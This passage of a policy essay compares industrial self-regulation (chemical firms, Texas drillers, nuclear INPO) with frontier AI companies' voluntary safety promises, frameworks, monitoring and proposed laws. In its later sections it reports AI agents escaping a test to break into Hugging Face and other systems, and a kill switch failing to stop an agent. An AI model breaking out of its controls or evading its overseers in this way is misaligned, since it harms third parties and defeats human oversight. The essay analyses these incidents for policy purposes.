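In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found worse results. They looked for reasons to join the programme that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, Dow might join because of pressure over a plant in New Jersey, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too. Across 3,278 plants, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants. An earlier version with fewer plants, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated an effect on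 air pollution per employee between a 2% fall and a 12% rise. The size of any increase is therefore uncertain, but neither version found a meaningful average reduction.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the companies prevented accidents but neglected pollution for financial reasons. An accident did about $26 million of damage to property alone and could raise a company's insurance and legal costs. Managers could often prevent one by paying closer attention, and workers had strong reasons to help. Cutting pollution usually meant buying expensive equipment, and no law limited several of the chemicals, so a company saved little by releasing less. This is probably the clearest sign that firms protect themselves better than they protect others, because the same companies had made the same promise about both accidents and pollution.

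Workers' safety still depends partly on enforcement. Gray and Scholz estimated in *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* that 10% more workplace inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2%. Voluntary programmes may weaken enforcement. Li and Khanna (2018) found in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* that Responsible Care members received fewer planned inspections than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones. Officials may be tempted to reward the Accord's signatories in the same way before anyone knows whether those companies have become safer.

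### Drillers who could go bankrupt

Small oil and gas companies in Texas could once easily avoid paying for damage to other people's land and water by going bankrupt. They could also leave old wells unsealed, and these can leak methane or contaminate groundwater for years. A 2001 law required drillers to buy cover for damage beyond what they could pay for themselves. Insurers based the price on each driller's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

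*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to measure what changed. Each company had to comply at its next licence renewal, and it could not choose the timing because the state had assigned the renewal months. According to the paper's online appendix, drillers leaving the industry abandoned 65% fewer wells for each lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25%, and blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, fell by 69%. A comparison with neighbouring Louisiana, which did not adopt the rule, puts the fall in blowouts at 51%.

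Small drillers committed far fewer violations after the law, but large ones hardly changed. This fits Shavell's theory of judgment-proof companies, since the large drillers could already pay for the damage they caused. Part of the improvement came from companies leaving the industry. About 28% of the smallest fifth of drillers left in the year the requirement took effect, compared with 17% the year before. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. The law did not prescribe drilling methods, so it is an encouraging precedent for proposals to make AI developers carry insurance, at least those developers that could not pay for the harm they might cause.

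The benefits to Texas have not lasted well. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas, counts 10,029 orphaned wells in its *Oilfield Cleanup Program Annual Report* (2025). Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* reports that the state still uses bond amounts from the early 1990s, which are far too low to cover the $20,000 to $40,000 it costs to plug a well.

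Owners can also transfer a well instead of plugging it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that low-revenue American wells are especially likely to go to low-revenue companies, and that owners are less likely to plug a well after it changes hands. Compulsory insurance for AI could fail in similar ways if legislators never raised the required amount, or if a developer could transfer a risky model to a company with no assets.

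### Results that do not fit

The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, and the companies that sped up their reductions most were those that had made no promises under Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme drew public attention to the companies that had not joined. Publicity may therefore protect outsiders who have no other way to influence a company. But the public could see the emissions only because federal law had required plants to report them since 1987.

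Another result casts doubt on whether audits can make self-regulation work. The chemical association eventually required members to get independent certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) compared 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study may have missed a modest benefit, and members may already have made the easy improvements. Still, the result matters because certification was the obvious remedy for the programme's weaknesses, and the Accord relies on something similar.

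### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

The best-known success of self-regulation followed the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The companies that ran American reactors realised that an accident at any plant could lead to the closure of all of them. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants and shares good practice between them.

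In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, Joseph Rees judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He also argued that INPO depended on the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown. Operators therefore knew that if they ignored INPO, they risked a shutdown as well as the disapproval of their peers.

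Nobody can say precisely how much credit INPO deserves, because all the operators joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is typical of industries with few companies, which is partly why they studied the chemical industry.

### What made self-regulation work

Andrew King has also described what effective programmes have in common, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* They discipline members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. They have clear, impartial checks, often by outsiders, and they give members a forum for revising the rules. Rees's account of INPO adds that it had few members and that price regulation reduced the competition between them. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions:

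| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier AI under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for falling short | The NRC could close a reactor | Expulsion, which the association did not use | None in the text |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Regulator in reserve | The NRC | Environmental and workplace agencies, with gaps in the pollution rules | Agencies that can act, but without a safety standard |
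| Impartial checks | Inspectors from INPO and the NRC | None required | An auditor that the developer chooses |
| Few members | Yes | No, up to 160 companies | Yes, six |
| Weak competition | Yes | No | No |

AI companies share a reputation to some extent. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the White House summoned the whole industry. But AI companies also compete for customers, while nuclear operators each had their own territory and customers, so they usually gained nothing from another operator's accident. When an AI developer has an accident, a rival can offer its customers a product that looks safer. That gives the rival a reason to be careful itself, but much less reason to help the other developer improve.

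A shared reputation can also lead companies to work on their image instead of the danger. Fishermen who overfish will run out of fish whatever the public thinks of them, but King and Lenox point out that a chemical association can protect its members by changing public opinion. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Yet members' pollution was falling no faster than non-members'. Zuckerberg hopes the Accord will give people more confidence in AI, but that would be good only if the models also become safer.

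Six companies should find it easier to monitor one another than 160 did, but this helps only if someone can punish violations. Antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on each other, which is partly why Responsible Care's were so mild. City Journal's proposed body might avoid these restrictions because it would get its powers from Congress.

A threat improves companies' behaviour only if they know how to avoid it. Reactor operators could read the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, but the United States has no equivalent regulator for AI, and developers have no such standard to prepare for, as June's order against Anthropic showed.

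Competition is probably the biggest difference between nuclear power and AI. The utilities that founded INPO recovered most of their costs through regulated prices, so a utility that spent more on safety did not fall behind a rival. Hausman found that reactors became safer after they lost this protection, so it was not essential. But by then INPO and the NRC had been inspecting them for about two decades. A safer reactor also sold more electricity, whereas extra safety tests delay an AI model's release.

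Outsiders also know much less about AI than they did about chemicals. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because plants had to report their emissions every year, and they thought such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Researchers have no comparably complete data on escapes, break-ins or failed safeguards at AI companies. All six signatories also joined the Accord on the same day, which leaves no obvious group to compare them with. It may therefore be hard to tell whether the Accord prevents accidents. A law requiring every developer to report such incidents would at least let researchers see whether they were becoming rarer.

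## How AI companies have behaved without binding rules

Nobody keeps a complete public record of accidents at AI companies, but outsiders can check some of the companies' many safety promises and look for times when a company gave something up to make its models safer. The evidence from 2023 and 2024 is the easiest to interpret, because hardly any laws dealt specifically with frontier models then. California and the European Union have since introduced a few, so a company that behaves well in 2026 may be keeping its word, obeying the law or trying to prevent a stricter one.

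### Promises to the Biden White House

In July 2023, seven companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's administration. They promised, among other things, to red-team their own models (attack them to find dangers), guard the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who reported flaws. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept these commitments by the end of 2024.

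The promises were often vague, such as one about "empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues therefore divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the original text, and wrote down what would count as a yes. For the question about trust and safety teams, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only documents published by the company itself counted, so leaks and news reports did not affect the scores. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole research team discussed the rest.

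OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), while Anthropic scored 80% and Google 76.7%. The average was 53%. Apple came last with 13.3%, although it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The companies that build the most capable models generally did better, partly because some of the promises made little sense for companies that mostly use other people's models.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. They had promised cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees could access the weights. None of the 16 companies could show all three, 11 could not show any, and the average score was 17%. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34% and half the companies scored zero. Only Google and the start-up Inflection could show that they had empowered their safety teams.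 Every company published what its models could do, which also helps advertise them.

These scores may be too low, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could have excellent security for its model weights and say nothing about it, since a detailed description would help thieves. It might also lack permission to reveal what it had told the government or another company. But a reward for reporting flaws is useless if nobody has heard of it, so a company that hasn't publicly mentioned one probably doesn't have one.

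In other ways the scoring was generous. Companies whose models don't generate images or audio got full marks on watermarking. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety charities, even though the encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from investigators. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the promises changed the companies' behaviour, because a company that red-teamed its models in 2024 might have done so anyway. Some of the companies also had legal duties, because an executive order that Biden signed in October 2023 required them to report to the government.

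The low scores are still a fair criticism of the arrangement, though not necessarily of every company. The White House asked for public promises but set up no way to check them, so a year and a half later nobody outside the companies could say how many they had kept. The Accord largely shares this lack of outside checks.

### Newer and harsher grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is less favorable to the companies. The institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven experts graded the companies against fixed standards rather than against one another. The grades covered six areas, including tests for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D+ for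 existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

Five of the six companies that later signed the Accord had also made the 2023 promises, and the institute graded all of the six except Nvidia:

| Accord signatory | Score on the 2023 promises (Wang and colleagues) | Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C |
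| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ |
| Google | 76.7% | C (for Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | F |

The two rankings put the companies in nearly the same order despite quite different methods, so the order is probably about right. However, both rely heavily on what companies disclose, so a secretive company with good safeguards would rank low in both.

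The grades themselves depend more on the graders. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of them are known for their fears about advanced AI, including Stuart Russell, who wants developers to prove that their models are safe before release. Mistral, the French developer that came last, told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. A grader less worried than Russell could give Anthropic a B on the same evidence.

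It would be hard to judge xAI as kindly. The institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking worrying test results to decisions about releasing a model. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, less than four months before Elon Musk signed the Accord on xAI's behalf. Its grades also don't take into account the break-ins at other companies by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which the two developers disclosed after the cut-off.

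### Promises to pause

The graders complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. The companies had made these promises in their safety frameworks, which set out what a company will test for and what it will do if the results are bad.

Anthropic's change is the easiest to follow because the company publishes every version of its policy with a list of revisions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports.

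The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives the reasoning at more length. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but says it wants to be prepared. In place of the old promise, it makes three that depend on its competitors:

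- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead,** it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **If every competitor at the same level can make such an argument,** it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- **If one competitor has a much better safeguard** that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

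None of these covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when a promise to pause would matter most. The first two also apply only to models that Anthropic calls highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of its own progress. In July Anthropic clarified that a model does not qualify if it merely makes up for a slowdown in progress from other causes.

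The new policy is stricter in some ways. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it must admit when it thinks a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in who sits on the board, must approve the decision. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the three promises don't cover. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, although GovAI's first reaction to the change was rather negative.

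Many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. That conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic kept to its policy for more than two years and announced the change openly instead of ignoring the old text. But the original promise was useful because it was supposed to hold when keeping it became expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it before that happened.

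OpenAI has also loosened its own rules. It had once said that it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now release "high risk" models with suitable precautions, and would consider releasing one with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if it first confirms that the rival has released such a model without comparable safeguards, and judges that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce what it is doing and stay more careful than the rival.

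By 2025, Google DeepMind had written that some of its safeguards would help society only if other developers adopted similar ones. It has since extended its safety framework to cover models that manipulate people, models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and models in use inside the company. But the Future of Life Institute could not determine who at Google DeepMind, apart from its executives, had the power to stop a release.

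Economic theory offers some support for conditional promises. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint sometimes depends on trust between rivals, and a promise to match a careful competitor could help build that trust. But Anthropic will act only on "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, who keep most of that evidence private. Unless outside evaluators can see it and describe it to rivals, the conditions may never be met, and a company that wanted to continue could always use the lack of evidence as an excuse.

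Developers now say they want common rules for this reason. In late 2026 OpenAI asked the leading companies to agree that each would prove its safeguards were adequate before crossing the next threshold of capability, so that careful companies would not lose business to careless ones. It also said it would rather not build superintelligent AI than risk losing control of it, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

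### What OpenAI's framework guarantees

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined what OpenAI's April 2025 framework would prevent anyone at the company from doing. They used a method from the study of design that distinguishes, for example, a speed bump, which discourages drivers from speeding, from a locked gate, which blocks their way. They sorted each passage of the framework by whether it only allows an action, encourages it, requests it or demands it.

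An analysis of OpenAI's safety framework found that it makes many requests but no demands. The framework asks for systematic tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can improve itself. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior employees, recommends safeguards. But the chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, appoints the panel, sets its budget, and may reject its advice or decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions.

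Some of these criticisms are weak. Coggins and colleagues say that the framework requires nothing, partly because it is only a PDF file, but by that standard no voluntary policy could require anything. They also object that it sets aside most of the 24 risk categories in an MIT database, but a policy about disasters that could kill thousands of people need not cover bias in chatbots. And they state that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helps lead the board committee, although he had left it in September 2024.

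Their point about the chief executive's power is stronger, and it doesn't depend on how verbs are classified. A safety panel that the chief executive appoints and can overrule will work well under a careful chief executive, but it offers much less protection against a reckless one, or against a careful one who is about to lose to a competitor. The Future of Life Institute found the same weakness in 2026 and recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to overrule the panel.

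OpenAI has apparently not changed the framework itself since then, though it has changed a good deal around it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how it complies with Californian and European law, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". On 18 August, after the Hugging Face break-in, it promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this a rewrite. Two weeks later OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "critical" level for hacking.

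By November, OpenAI's practice had become stricter than its written framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and from there to the public. But it says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's conclusions. As of early December, OpenAI does not seem to have published a revised framework.

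Astra is also the best test so far of the clause about rivals. OpenAI declared Astra critical and added protections that it expected would "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work" by customers, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. It might instead have argued that Anthropic's Mythos models had already made powerful hacking tools available, and kept its own safeguards as they were. The framework did not force OpenAI to add protections, in Coggins and colleagues' sense, but it seems to have influenced the decision.

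### What the companies disclosed about the break-ins

OpenAI made its disclosure about Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed its models' three break-ins on 30 July, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. Later that year, a kill switch failed to stop an OpenAI agent, and the Philadelphia police received a false tip.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that before the break-in, the company had focused its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every test or training run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all such runs with its more capable models. If the monitoring system raises its most serious alarm, staff must stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

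The incidents are strong evidence against leaving safety entirely to developers, because both companies had good reasons to prevent them and still failed. Both had reputations to protect and engineers who understood the danger, and OpenAI also had its own computer systems to defend. Neither company was obviously trying to save money at the public's expense. They overestimated their safeguards, a kind of mistake that economic models of profit-seeking firms tend to leave out.

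The disclosures are partly to the companies' credit. OpenAI had little choice, since Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion and gone to the police. Anthropic deserves more credit, because its victims had noticed nothing and it could probably have kept quiet. But it looked through its records only after OpenAI's announcement, when any later leak would have been much more embarrassing. California also requires large developers to report some serious incidents to the state, so both companies made their decisions with some reporting law already in place.

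### Delays and other sacrifices

Promises are easy to make before keeping them requires a sacrifice, so sacrifices are better evidence of what companies will do. OpenAI made several after the Hugging Face break-in. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to Business Standard, and many smaller experiments for longer. It also added monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. OpenAI says it halted work on its most powerful models again in September, and it later held back GPT-6.1 Astra until it could meet its safety standards.

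The delays were a real sacrifice in an industry where a new generation of models may last only weeks. But they followed a humiliating failure, and the US government had shown in June that it could take a model off the market. A company in OpenAI's position would have been unwise to carry on as before, whatever it thought about safety. The delays therefore show that a developer will slow down after an accident, as airlines and chemical companies often have, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do before one.

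Anthropic has a better example of restraint before any accident. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that in April 2026 the company released its Mythos model to only a handful of trusted organisations, because the model was so good at finding security flaws that criminals could have used it to do great damage. That was two months before the government's order, and no law seems to have required it. The decision presumably cost Anthropic some sales, though having a model too dangerous to sell is also quite good publicity. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead over competitors for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can't easily check this, because nobody knows what the company would have earned otherwise.

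In February 2026, in describing why Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. This proved too pessimistic. In the following months, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks. But Li Gan's model of the race suggests that labs that could bind one another would choose to take years longer, for purely selfish reasons. Delays of a few weeks fit the theory fairly well, because companies will accept a small competitive loss on their own but not a large one.

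Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

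Removing the material makes more sense for Moonshot than it would for OpenAI, because Moonshot published the model's weights in November. Anyone who downloads them can strip out the usual refusals, but adding knowledge the model never learned is harder. Even so, the public now has a model far better at hacking than its predecessor, and skilled users could train it further on the missing material. The case undermines the claim that Chinese companies will do nothing for safety while American ones hold back, but it also shows that a company can take a voluntary safety measure while sacrificing little.

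Anthropic and OpenAI faced a harder choice when their models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. The companies told the government. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), they said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards against models helping people develop new attacks. Scientists usually want to publish discoveries like this, but these two fierce competitors agreed not to publicize the details of theirs.

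The government was again involved. The National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' statement announced no pause. So they accepted secrecy, which also protects them from blame if somebody exploits the flaws, but have not publicly accepted the limits that would have slowed their research.

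Companies also set themselves smaller goals that get less attention. Anthropic aimed to build an automated system that would find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It had only moderate confidence of doing this by January 2027, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it succeeded on 6 October 2026. Anthropic itself chose the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result. The goal still seems sensible, and a regulator might not have thought of it.

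### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators could settle many of these doubts if they had enough access. By the end of November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with the embedded evaluators it had promised in September. The company has therefore at least started to keep its promise within about two months, though no law required it. The public does not yet know how much access the evaluators have. The best evidence that they have enough would be a report from them with findings unwelcome to Anthropic.

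Anthropic promises less in its written policy. It says it will "work toward" regular outside reviews of its risk reports, but it is required to commission one only when a report covers a highly capable model and the published version leaves out so much that a competent outsider could not judge the risk from it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review, and since April the reviewers have needed its approval.

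The rules for choosing reviewers are good, and considerably better than anything in the Accord. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its employees, and they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. If the Accord's other signatories adopted the same rules for their auditors, they would answer much of the criticism that companies hire the people who judge them.

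OpenAI has a longer record of letting outsiders test its models before release, which is partly why the Future of Life Institute ranked it first for assessing risks. But evaluators learn a lot from talking with staff, who know which tests went badly and which questions to ask. A dispute in October raised doubts about how freely OpenAI's staff can talk.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, one of the two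 organisations assessing the Hugging Face break-in, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that invites evaluators in must still protect some secrets, such as unfixed security flaws, and it may fairly dismiss people who are careless with them. But OpenAI wrote the policies, ran the investigation and holds most of the evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers were careless or were dismissed because they were inconvenient. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, the damage doesn't depend on who was at fault, because employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less.

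The dispute is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI punishes people for raising concerns, but good evidence that access granted on a company's own terms can easily be lost. California law protects some AI company employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not appear to cover conversations with a private evaluator such as METR.

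## Whether governments would do better

AI companies have weakened their promises and lost control of some of their models, but a government might do worse. Congress passes few laws, regulators sometimes end up serving the companies they regulate, and a president can use a power meant for safety to retaliate against an opponent. A fair comparison has to look at how companies and governments have actually behaved, and Europe and a few American states have now started to regulate frontier AI.

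### What the law requires now

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

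Much of the detail of the EU's rules is in a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that signatories must assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, but may define their own risk tiers and criteria for accepting a risk. So even the EU leaves developers a good deal of say over how much risk is acceptable.

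California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is nearly identical, but it requires incident reports within 72 hours and makes developers register with the state. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Neither law provides for independent verification of what the companies report.

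SB 53 mainly makes a company's own promises enforceable. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than a millionth of OpenAI's valuation. A developer may also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, if it publishes the new version within 30 days. SB 53 is still better than a bare promise, because a company that secretly ignores its framework is breaking the law.

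According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the reporting duty in the state laws generally covers an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, or if a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls. It is unclear, then, whether a developer would have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that California published recommendations for stronger legislation in November, including safety standards, continuing oversight and emergency measures.

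The EU's new powers are about to face their first serious test. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Any fine is probably a long way off, and the Commission may lack the authority to impose one. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such model tests outside the law.

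### Models that stay inside the company

The lawyers have a point, because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company sells a system or puts it into service. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, and most of them were running an unreleased model.

Kwon and Casper warned of this kind of problem in January 2026, six months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Companies often run the models they use internally with fewer safeguards and give them access to private code and computing systems that no customer would get. Kwon and Casper found three gaps in how the EU rules, the two state laws and a 2025 Senate bill treat this internal deployment.

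- **It is often unclear when the law applies.** They think the AI Act probably covers a system that a company puts into service for its "own use", and that the exemption for scientific research is too narrow to cover a model that helps to build commercial products. No court has tested this reading. California and New York require a review before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word.
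- **Internal models change between reviews.** A company might assess a model in January and then train it further every day in February. By March it could be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to report under criteria the company wrote itself.
- **Regulators don't know what exists.** A model on sale attracts complaints, researchers and journalists, but an internal one attracts nobody. The Senate bill would let officials demand a developer's code and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

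The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, has the first of these gaps even though it was a response to the break-in. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown and fine a company $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. As written, it apparently would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

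Legislators could close the gap by basing a developer's duties on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. Kwon and Casper warn that regulators would have trouble verifying this because they would depend on the company's description. A limit on the computing power a model uses would be easier to check, but it might catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

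Better questions would also help. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking what share of the changes to a developer's training process a human expert reviews, how long its models work without anyone steering them, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors. Developers could publish a summary and send the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. California already collects quarterly summaries, which questions like these could make much more informative.

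### Three bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none had become law. Hashim and colleagues find the proposals similar in structure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the mildest. The July version applied to any company that had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Those companies would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and let independent verification organisations review them (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The revised version adds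 disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would mostly continue to choose their own.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The bill would also rely on private verifiers, but developers would need government approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had argued in October that there was "too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary safeguards to work, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

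The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal use and release. The government would set safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI, the federal testing centre, could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a minimum of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

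| Bill | Finds the method | Sets the acceptable risk | Checks the result | Can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Developer | Mostly the developer, until the government judges a model dangerous | Independent verification organisations | Government |
| MONITOR Act | Developer | Government, when it decides whether to approve a release | Independent verification organisations | Government, by withholding approval |
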